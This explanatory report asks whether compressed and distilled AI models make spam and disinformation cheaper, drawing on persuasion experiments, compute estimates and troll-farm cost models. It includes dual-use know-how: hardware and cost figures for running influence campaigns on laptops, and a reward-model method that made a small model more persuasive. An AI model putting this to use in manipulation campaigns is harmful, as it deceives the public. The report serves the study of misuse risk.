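# Do smaller generative models make spam and disinformation easier, and what access controls are proposed?

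## What is model compression, and why might it help spammers and propagandists?

Model compression is any method that puts much of a large AI model's ability into a smaller or cheaper one. Developers compress models because large ones are expensive to run. A compressed model answers faster, costs less per answer and often fits on the user's own laptop or phone. Many researchers who develop these methods warn in their papers that making text and images cheap to generate also makes them cheap for spammers and propagandists. They usually recommend controlling who can access the models and monitoring how people use them.

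### Generative models and who can reach them

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the output resembles the examples. Models often have billions of parameters; an "8B" model has 8 billion.

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 runs. In the simplest designs, every run uses every parameter, so halving the number of parameters roughly halves the arithmetic and makes the model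 cheaper to run. The cost of running a trained model to produce one output is its inference cost.

A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or an API (a programming interface). The developer can read their requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer does not see how they use it.

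A model can get smaller, its weights can become public, and its use can escape monitoring, and each of these can happen without the others. A developer can compress a model and keep the small version on its own servers, where it is cheap to run and the developer can still monitor its use. Someone else can run a very large open-weight model on rented machines, without compression or oversight by its developer. Compression lowers hardware costs for people who want to run a model privately, but it does not make the model's weights public.

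### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs or internal probabilities of a larger "teacher". In ordinary training, a model learns to predict only the word that actually comes next at each position in the training text. Researchers call that word a hard label. A teacher can give the student more information by supplying a soft label, which is its whole list of probabilities for the next word.

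*WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a soft label. For a text that breaks off at "Sarah is upset because she couldn't", the teacher model assigned a probability of 0.19 each to "speak", "express", "share" and "get", and 0.03 to "voice". A student trained on this soft label can learn that the first four words are about equally good and the fifth is possible, whereas a hard label would treat one word as right and the other four as no better than "banana". *You Don't Need Aligned Representations* (Etcibasi and Cinbis, 2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, where soft labels show which categories resemble each other and hard labels discard that information.

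The student trains by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its probabilities lie from the teacher's. In the classic version the loss is

L = Σₗ Σᵢ p(i | cₗ) · log [ p(i | cₗ) / q(i | cₗ) ]

where cₗ is the prompt plus all the text before position l, i runs over the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree and positive otherwise. Na and colleagues compared two students on the sentence about Sarah. One gave "share" a probability of 0.07 and the other gave it 0.02, against the teacher's 0.19. With natural logarithms, that word adds about 0.19 to the first student's loss and 0.43 to the second's, so training on this loss would push the second student harder to take "share" seriously. Over millions of positions, such corrections carry a good deal of the teacher's behaviour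 into the student.

All this requires the teacher's probabilities, but the developers of hosted models generally return only text. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes white-box distillation, in which the trainer can see inside the teacher, from black-box distillation, in which the trainer sees only the teacher's replies. The simplest black-box method is to collect many replies and train the student on them as if they were the right answers. A known weakness of this method is that the student trains on the teacher's sentences but in use has to continue its own, including its own mistakes.

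A newer family of methods adds a critic, another model that learns to tell the teacher's replies from the student's. The student writes several replies to each prompt, the critic scores them, and training makes the student more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. Cui and colleagues improved how training uses these scores and tested their method on a 3-billion-parameter student, with OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and eight replies per prompt. A judge model rated the student's reply above a reference answer 11.9% of the time before distillation, 18.4% after simple copying and 45.3% with their method. The teacher scored 53.2%.

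That result is close to the teacher's, but it covers only chat prompts and was rated by another model. Results in mathematics were mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 46.4% of a set of maths problems before distillation, 39.8% after simple copying, and 49.6% with the new method. So a student can pick up its teacher's style but lose some of its own ability, which might not matter to a propagandist.

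Black-box distillation also lets a hosted model serve as a teacher even if its developer never releases the weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term "illicit distillation" for large-scale, covert and unauthorized collection of a model's outputs for this purpose.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores a model's numbers, called parameters, with fewer bits. A model's 8 billion parameters fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. At 4 bits each, they fill 4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

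Storing each parameter in 4 bits loses precision, because 4 bits can represent only 16 values. Suppose the permitted values for some group of parameters run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. A parameter of 0.137 becomes 0.1, and the model uses the rounded number from then on. Practical schemes choose a separate step size for each small group of parameters, which reduces the errors but makes the file slightly larger. The model also runs faster, because the machine must fetch the parameters from memory for every token, and they now take up a quarter as much space.

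Many quantization methods need no retraining, so anyone who has a model's weights can quantize it on modest equipment. A developer who publishes only the large version has in effect published the quantized versions too, which matters for any policy that tries to treat small models differently from large ones.

Pruning removes the parts of a trained model that contribute little to its output. The crudest method sets parameters that are already close to zero to exactly zero, since they hardly affect the output. This saves time only if the software can skip the zeros. Other methods remove whole units or layers, which produces a smaller network that runs on ordinary software, and then retrain it briefly to restore lost performance.

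These methods can be combined. A developer might distil a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, into one with 8 billion parameters, and a user might then quantize the smaller model to 4 bits. The result takes up 4 gigabytes, one thirty-fifth the size of the original.

### Image generators take fewer steps

With image generators, much of the work on distillation aims at speed and leaves the size of the model alone. These models start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many small steps. Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Matching*, describe the process as travel along a path. At each point the network supplies a direction and a speed, and the software moves the picture a short way along:

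new picture = old picture + velocity × length of step

The path curves, so long steps stray from it and make the image worse. A good image therefore takes dozens of runs of the network or more. In one family of methods, the teacher first traces the whole path. The student then learns to move in a straight line between the path's two ends, or between a few points along it, which takes few steps.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation*, used a different method for the same purpose. Their student learns to match the overall spread of images that the teacher produces, at randomly chosen points in the generation process. Starting from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open-weight image generator, they cut the number of network runs per image from 100 to 4. The student scored above the teacher on four of five automatic measures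 of quality, and made an image of about a million pixels in a quarter of a second on one graphics processor. Training took around 24 hours on 16 data-centre chips. The student has as many parameters as its teacher and needs as much memory to store them, but each image takes far less computation.

### The warning

Spam is unsolicited material sent or posted in bulk, usually to sell something or to defraud. Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term that includes falsehoods people repeat in good faith. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift opinion, often through fake accounts or fake news sites. Everything it publishes may be true, and the only deception may be about who is speaking.

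*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) warns in an appendix on broader impacts that better small generative models "lower the cost of producing large volumes of text", which can help with spam, misleading content and impersonation. The remedies it lists include watermarks, tools that record where a text came from, and "access controls when the resulting model is capable enough for misuse". Diffusion language models fill in a masked text over several steps, many positions at a time, while most language models write from left to right.

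Sun and colleagues' own student models come nowhere near meeting that condition. The larger one has 93 million parameters, compared with its teacher's 7 billion. It scored about 27% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, where guessing gets 25%. The smaller one has 10.5 million parameters and beat its teacher on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a second model predicts the text (24.75 against 27.04, where lower is better). But its published sample includes the sentence "It's always hard for the so good think feel great," which would be useless to a spammer. The researchers plan to release their models, which is consistent with their recommendations. Their warning is about what the method could make possible as student models improve.

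Cui and colleagues' work is more directly relevant to misuse, since their student models can hold a conversation. They name "low-cost spam generation, manipulative persuasion, or unsafe domain advice" as possible misuses, and call for stronger safety evaluation, misuse screening and constraints on deployment. Na and colleagues list misinformation among the existing risks of language models, and say such risks "may become more accessible at lower computational cost" as small models get better at imitating large ones. They call for research on monitoring.

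Liu and colleagues disagree. They mention misinformation and copyright infringement as possible misuses of generated images, but argue that these risks are "largely inherited from the underlying teacher model rather than amplified by our method", since the student makes no kind of picture that the teacher could not already make.

This is a fair point about capability, but the same paragraph opens with the claim that the method cuts inference cost by an order of magnitude, which is the change that worries Sun and colleagues. The two positions are compatible, because distillation leaves the harm a single output can do about the same, or slightly lower, while increasing the number of outputs a given budget buys. Whether that amplifies the risk depends on whether the price of generation was holding anyone back, and neither side offers evidence on this. If it was, the argument from inheritance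 misses the danger, and if it wasn't, the warning about cheap text also loses most of its force.

### Where the impact statements come from

Many technical papers contain a paragraph of this kind because a conference checklist prompts it. The papers by Sun et al., Cui et al. and Na et al. all include the checklist from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. On it, authors state whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society. The guidance lists disinformation first among its examples of harm, followed by fake profiles and surveillance, and suggests remedies such as "gated release of models" and "mechanisms for monitoring misuse". A separate question covers safeguards, such as access restrictions and safety filters, for any release with a high risk of misuse.

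The impact statements closely resemble the guidance. Their authors are experts in machine learning with no particular reason to know about troll farms, and the form they fill in suggests both a harm and a remedy. None of the four impact statements cites a study of spammers or propagandists, and none of the papers measures how much an operator would save.

Under the guidance, disinformation is also a legitimate concern for work that improves the quality of generative models, but researchers who develop generic optimization methods don't need to point out that people could use them to train deepfake generators faster. Compression fits partly in both categories because it makes generators cheaper to run, which may be part of why careful authors reach different conclusions about it.

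These statements are reasoned expectations, and readers should weigh them as such. The people who make them understand the cost of running a model, and that part of their reasoning is sound. But a hundred papers with the same paragraph would not be a hundred pieces of evidence, because their authors are answering the same prompt.

### What the warning assumes

The argument that cheap small models will worsen spam and disinformation, and that access should therefore be controlled, rests on several premises, each of which evidence can support or undermine. The warning is right only if premises 1 to 4 below are all true. Premise 5 concerns only the remedy, so controlling access could be useless even if the warning is right.

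1. **Small models are good enough.** An operator needs text that readers will accept, with little or no editing. The 10.5-million-parameter student fails this test, and a 3-billion-parameter student that nearly matches GPT-5-Chat in the eyes of a judge model might pass it. The threshold matters more than the average quality, and the size a model needs to reach it has been falling. Experiments on persuasion can show where it lies.

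2. **The cost of text limits campaigns.** Operators also pay for accounts, web hosting, staff and ways around the platforms' defences. If writing makes up 5% of a budget, then free writing saves 5%. And an operator who already has more text than he can distribute gains nothing from a larger supply.

3. **Operators will switch to small models.** They save money only if they use the cheaper tool. A large hosted model may already cost so little that its better prose is worth the price, even at some risk of losing the account. They may also switch for a reason other than price, namely that nobody watches a model on their own machine. Documented campaigns show what operators in fact use.

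4. **More text does more harm.** Here spam and propaganda come apart. A spammer can profit from a tiny rate of response, so extra messages that get past the filters bring in extra money. A propagandist needs people to see the material and to change their minds, and a thousand more articles on a site without readers achieve neither.

5. **Access can be controlled.** While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can set conditions and enforce them. Once the weights are public, copies sit on machines that the developer cannot reach. Control over a finished model also does nothing about the recipe: Cui and colleagues release no model, but their code is public, and anyone with a suitable student, a few data-centre chips and a teacher to question can repeat the work.

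## How small a model can write convincing messages, and what does it cost to run?

The warning's first premise is that a small model can write usable text. Some researchers track how large a model must be to reach a given score on standard tests. These scores cover thousands of models and show how fast the minimum size is falling, but they don't measure whether the text persuades people. Only experiments on people measure that, by showing them messages from models of different sizes and checking whether their opinions change.

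### The size of a capable model is falling

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, tracked how the size of models that beat a given test score changed over time. It used results for more than 5,000 open-weight language models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests, which cover following instructions, mathematics, graduate-level science, broad knowledge and two kinds of reasoning. Puri then ranked all the models that had beaten a certain average by a given date from smallest to largest, and recorded the size of the model a quarter of the way up. For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The trend was similar when each test was analysed separately.

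Cutting a model's parameters tenfold can make it small enough to fit on a laptop. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes, which is too much for most home computers, while one with 7 billion takes up 3.5 gigabytes.

The exact figure deserves some caution because it depends on which models people upload as well as on how good small models have become. If hobbyists post a thousand slightly altered copies of one good 7-billion-parameter model, the point a quarter of the way up the line moves towards 7 billion, even though small models are no better. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have trained their models to do well on these tests, which would raise the scores without making the models more useful.

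The data are also old. The preprint is dated January 2026, but Puri consulted many of its online sources in May 2025, and the best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%. The year of the tenfold fall therefore probably ended in the first half of 2025. None of the six tests requires a model to persuade anyone or to sound like an ordinary person on social media.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

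That comparison covers the most capable open-weight models of any size, many of which are far too large for a home computer. For small models, an earlier analysis by Epoch AI is more useful. It found that models that can run on a single top-of-the-range gaming card, an Nvidia RTX 5090 costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months before. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for specific tests.

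*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares results on 17 tests, gives some evidence for that last worry. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests, whose questions developers can see, and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public scores therefore seem to overstate open models' progress, but only by about four months. If these lags have held, a $2,500 card can now run models about as good as the best hosted models of a year ago.

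### Past campaigns on a single chip

Puri then estimated how much computing power an attacker would need to repeat well-known campaigns using AI. The campaigns included the emails that cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015, a 2019 app that made fake nude images, fraud with cloned voices, and a network of automated Twitter accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum.

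Puri first broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and speech. He then measured how much arithmetic and memory bandwidth each piece required on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch from memory each second. Finally, Puri added up these requirements and divided by the length of the campaign. Many of the inputs are uncertain, such as the length of a post or the size of the model, so the simulation drew them at random from plausible ranges and repeated the calculation many times.

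The Twitter network is the closest of these cases to an influence operation. Its roughly 13,000 accounts posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks. The simulated version allowed for 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, over 15 to 30 days, from models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. At the lightest settings, the campaign needs 2.5 million tokens in 30 days, or about one token a second. At the heaviest, it needs 10 million tokens in 15 days, or 7.7 a second, compared with roughly three a second for a person reading aloud.

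For every campaign, much of the estimated range of computing needs was within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a chip for desktop computers. US export controls covered neither chip. Puri had widened each range tenfold in both directions to allow for extra steps, such as background research on a victim, and for more efficient software. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the top of every range. Puri uses these results to argue against regulating AI mainly by the amount of computing it needs.

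The simulation shows only that a cheap chip can produce enough tokens, not whether they are any good. Puri assumes models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and concedes that it is "not totally proven" that they could carry out the campaigns, but says that if they can't yet, they probably will soon. The simulation also assumes that the 13,000 accounts already exist, and those may have been harder to get than the tweets.

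### What 100,000 posts cost to write

A campaign of 100,000 posts, each 40 tokens (about 30 words) long, would total 4 million tokens. One machine generating 50 tokens a second would write them all in about 22 hours.

Whether 50 tokens a second is realistic depends mostly on how fast the machine can fetch the model's parameters from memory. When it writes one post at a time,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory

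An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 4 gigabytes, so a laptop that can fetch 200 gigabytes a second, as some can, can generate at most 50 tokens a second when writing one post at a time. Real speeds are somewhat lower, and a laptop with half the bandwidth would need about two days. A good gaming card has several times the bandwidth. An operator can also raise the total speed well past 50 tokens a second by having the machine write many posts at once, because it can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them.

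The electricity costs very little. If the laptop draws 100 watts and power costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, 22 hours of writing use 2.2 kilowatt-hours, which cost about 44 cents. These are round assumptions, but even at half the speed and ten times the wattage, the bill would be only about $9.

A hosted model costs more to use than one run on a laptop. In early 2023, OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for a version of GPT-4, so the 4 million tokens in 100,000 posts would have cost $480. Puri notes that GPT-4.1, which did about as well on many tests, was roughly 15 times cheaper. At that price the same posts would cost about $32, plus a small charge for reading the instructions. Switching to a laptop would then save around $30, a large share of the cost but hardly enough to decide whether anyone runs a campaign.

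Some of the posts will be useless. If the usable-output rate, p, is the share that an operator can post after at most a light edit, the model has to write 100,000 ÷ p posts to produce 100,000 usable ones. The laptop's electricity bill doubles to 88 cents if p is 0.5 and rises to $4.40 if p is 0.1. Both amounts are small, but at p = 0.1 somebody has to find the good posts among a million, and a person's time costs far more than the electricity. A small model's writing quality therefore matters much more than its running cost.

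### Single messages: a low threshold

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested single messages, which are similar to social media posts or bulk emails. In the experiment, 25,982 US adults each gave their opinion on one of ten policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. A control group answered without reading anything. The others first read a message of about 200 words, written either by a person or by one of 24 language models.

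Of these models, 22 were open-weight and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the best hosted models when the experiment ran in the spring of 2024. Each model wrote three messages on each issue. The researchers measured a message's effect as the difference in average opinion between its readers and the control group.

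A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a line on which the effect rises by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. On that line, a tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10), whether from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or from 70 billion to 700 billion.

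A gain of 2.9 points is not trivial next to an average of 5.8, so the case for small models rests more on the direct comparisons. Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, did not differ significantly from either hosted model, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was similarly persuasive. A curve that flattens out for large models also fitted the data somewhat better than the line. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than a point. However, the comparisons used only 30 messages per model, so they could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two.

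To find out why the smallest models failed, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one mark for being legible, one for being on topic and one for arguing for the right side. Models that averaged two marks or fewer persuaded nobody. Persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 marks, and both hosted models scored the full three. Once the researchers took these marks into account, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The analysis was exploratory and cannot prove that basic competence explains the whole advantage of large models. But it suggests that a model must be able to follow simple instructions to write a persuasive short political message, and that further ability adds little.

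This supports the idea of a threshold, and the threshold is low. A 7-billion-parameter model from early 2024 was already above it, though Sun and colleagues' 10.5-million-parameter student model, which produced garbled sample text, would fall well below it.

The small models in this experiment wrote messages roughly as persuasive as those written by people, and no model did significantly better. That is enough for a propagandist who would otherwise have to pay human writers. Puri overstates the result by citing it as evidence that models with 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human control group, since the control group read nothing.

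Small models may also be harder to direct. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes an experiment in which the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at changing how persuasive its language was when told to. The survey does not generalize from this result, but an operator who wants posts in many different voices might have the same difficulty.

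### Conversations: size matters more

Operators can also have a model answer people one at a time, in replies or private messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments on this with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

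In the UK experiments, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller US studies in which neither interaction nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The UK experiments were much larger, so they could detect differences that smaller studies would miss. They also found only a small benefit from tailoring, of about 0.4 points.

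The first UK experiment compared models across a wide range of sizes. Most of the open-weight ones had received the same training in conversation, which makes it easier to attribute the differences to size. Hackenburg and colleagues report these average shifts in opinion:

| Model | Parameters | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 billion | 1.7 |
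| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 billion | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 billion | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 billion | 4.9 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 billion | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | not public | 8.4 |

In conversation, a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters had a little over 60% of GPT-4o's effect. The smallest model's effect was too weak to distinguish reliably from zero. Size therefore mattered more than it did for single messages, perhaps because a model must keep track of the argument and respond to the other person. The 32-billion-parameter model came much closer to GPT-4o, and at 4 bits it takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card.

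These models, including Qwen1.5 from early 2024, are now old, and newer models of the same size score far higher on general tests. The newer models are probably more persuasive too, but the gains on tests may not fully carry over to persuasion. The researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasiveness among the hosted models in the study, which their developers had trained in different ways.

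Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's training and instructions affected how persuasive it was. Across all the models, ten times as much computing in the original training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. This change of prompt, which costs nothing, therefore added more than the expected gain from ten times the computing. However, the strongest models benefited most from that prompt, so users of small models would gain less from it.

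The researchers also tried to train models specifically to persuade. They first fine-tuned a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the earlier experiment, but this made no significant difference. They then used a reward model, a separate model that predicts how far each possible reply will shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked the most promising one. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, level with or slightly ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

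Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment supports a weaker claim than the one he made in a University of Oxford press release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). He said that fine-tuning can make even a tiny model that anyone can download as persuasive as the huge systems that companies keep to themselves. In the experiment, fine-tuning the small model itself had almost no effect. The gain came from a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured before and after.

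To copy the method, a propagandist with a laptop would need either OpenAI's cooperation or his own scoring model, trained on tens of thousands of measured conversations. He would also have to generate 12 replies for every one he sends. The extra electricity is cheap, but the data would be expensive to collect. A small open-weight model might be able to do the scoring, and if someone published one, anybody could use it. The experiment did not test that, so for now the unaided result of 5 to 6 points is the better guide to what a small model can do.

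### Frontier models against expert persuaders

By 2026 the best hosted models were much more persuasive than human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several of these models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The team came mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

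The human participants ranged from ordinary crowd workers to 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models beat the crowd workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. After two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

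In a separate test, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from the same firm, which had raised funds for the charity from 2016 to 2023, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

This experiment included no small model, so its results do not show how persuasive a model running on a laptop can be. The crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama moved it by 5.2 in the earlier UK experiment. The two experiments used different issues, prompts and control groups, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that an unaided small model from 2024 was about as persuasive in conversation as an ordinary paid person. The best models of 2026 moved opinion by about 14 points.

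The models' lead depended on writing long replies quickly, which also bears on small models. On average, the debaters took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers forced it to write short replies at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups.

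A small model can also write quickly. At 50 tokens a second, it takes about eight seconds to write a 294-word reply (roughly 390 tokens), which is slower than a hosted model but more than ten times faster than a debater. If sheer volume of argument persuades people, a laptop is fast enough. It is less clear whether an 8-billion-parameter model could supply 37 relevant claims without repeating itself or drifting off the subject, and someone would need to test this.

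The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the opinion studies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically undetectable. The participants had also agreed to take a paid survey and talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give a stranger's social media account that much attention.

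### What distilled students lose

The evidence so far is about small models, which are not necessarily distilled. A developer can train a small model from scratch on ordinary text, and a distilled model can be fairly large. Comparing models of different sizes therefore does not directly show the effect of distillation.

The persuasion experiments include a little black-box distillation in its simplest form, though not under that name. The open-weight models in the single-message study could not follow instructions reliably at first, so Hackenburg and colleagues trained each of them on 10,000 examples from GPT-4 Alpaca, a public dataset with answers written by GPT-4. Before training, they removed every refusal and every phrase like "As an AI language model".

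Before choosing that dataset, the researchers ran a pilot with 2,325 people. They trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three public datasets containing replies by OpenAI's models, and compared them with the version that Llama's developer, Meta, had trained to follow instructions. The four versions were about equally persuasive. This suggests that for short political messages, training a small model on a stronger model's replies brings it to the threshold but makes it no more persuasive than ordinary instruction training does. Reaching the threshold took little effort, since 10,000 examples from a free public dataset were enough.

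Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies. Human raters thought the results were competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied replies did not cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge, and raters who didn't check the facts missed the difference.

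Later methods have reduced this problem but not removed it. In Cui and colleagues' mathematics test, simple copying made the student worse, much as the 2023 results would suggest, while their newer method made it slightly better. A student can therefore learn to sound like its teacher without losing its own skills. But its mathematics improved much less than its chat ratings, so style still seems to transfer more easily than ability.

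Inaccuracy is a serious shortcoming for most uses, but it may hardly matter for propaganda, because the people in these experiments did not reward accuracy. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

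In the 2025 conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. The small Llama got about 30% of its claims wrong, roughly the same share as the much larger GPT-4.5 in the same experiment. An operator who doesn't care about the truth can therefore use a student model with less factual knowledge than its teacher. Those gaps in knowledge would matter more in a campaign that depends on accurate local details, or in a long exchange with a reader who checks the claims.

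## How much does a cheaper model save a propagandist?

A laptop can write 100,000 short posts for about 44 cents' worth of electricity. How much this helps a propagandist depends on what he was paying for posts before. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares the cost of posts that people write with that of posts that a language model drafts and people check. Its prices are now old, but its simple formulas work just as well with new ones.

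### What a hand-written post costs

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs

w / L

Musser took the figures for pay and output from journalists who had investigated Russian troll farms, since troll farms don't publish their financial records. The best known is the Internet Research Agency, which paid staff to post under false identities. In 2014 and 2015 it advertised jobs at 40,000 rubles a month, or between $2.86 and $9.53 an hour, depending on the exchange rate and the length of the working week. In 2022 a reporter for the St Petersburg news site Fontanka applied for a job at Cyber Front Z, which seems to have links to the agency, and was offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Staff there had to write 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. Agency staff who ran Twitter accounts in 2014 had to write only five or six tweets an hour.

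Musser let the hourly wage (w) vary from $1.41 to $9.53 and the number of posts a person writes per hour (L) from 5 to 25, treating every value in each range as equally likely. A human-written post then costs between 6 cents and $1.91, and 44 cents on average.

That average mixes two different jobs. At Cyber Front Z's wages and quota, a comment cost between 6 and 14 cents. Musser estimates that the agency paid $3.62 to $5.44 an hour in 2014, which puts a tweet from one of its accounts at 58 cents to $1.09. An operation that floods comment sections therefore has much less to save on each post than one that keeps up convincing accounts. All these figures come from a few press reports about Russia, and wages elsewhere may be quite different.

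### What a reviewed post costs

Now suppose that a language model writes drafts and a person decides which to post, perhaps after a light edit. Let α be the number of drafts this person can request and check in the time it takes to write one post by hand. The reviewer gets through αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w/(αL) in wages plus the inference cost, IC. Only a share p of the drafts is usable, so the operator pays for 1/p drafts to get one post:

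cost per usable post = ( w/(αL) + IC ) / p

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Russian job ads and press reports |
| L | posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 | Russian press reports |
| α | drafts checked in the time it takes to write one post | 2 to 10 | studies of programmers using AI |
| IC | inference cost per draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | API prices in 2023 |
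| p | usable-output rate | any value from 0 to 1 | left open |

The range for α is the shakiest because nobody had timed propagandists, so it comes from studies of programmers. In one study, programmers accepted 25% of an AI tool's suggestions and became 6% more productive overall. To gain anything while rejecting three suggestions out of four, they must have handled each one about four times as fast as they could have written the code themselves. GitHub's study of its own coding assistant implies a figure of 9 or 10 if its users accepted suggestions at a similar rate. Musser also notes a trade-off between α and p, because a reviewer who repairs weak drafts ends up with more usable ones but gets through fewer in an hour.

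To estimate the inference cost, Musser assumed posts of 40 tokens. At the time, the standard version of GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens, or 0.24 cents a post, and a model from the Canadian company Cohere cost a quarter of that. Musser raised the upper limit tenfold, to 2.4 cents, to allow for operators who run a model on their own machines less efficiently than a large company would.

### When a language model starts to save money

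Reviewing is cheaper than writing when the cost of a reviewed post is below w/L. Rearranging that condition gives

p > 1/α + IC × L/w

The first term on the right is the cost of the reviewer's time and the second is the cost of inference, each as a fraction of the price of a hand-written post. Averaged over Musser's ranges, they are about 0.20 and 0.04, so a language model starts to save money when roughly a quarter of its drafts are usable. Musser drew 10,000 random sets of values from the ranges and found an average break-even point of 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.51. Free inference would lower the break-even point only to about a fifth.

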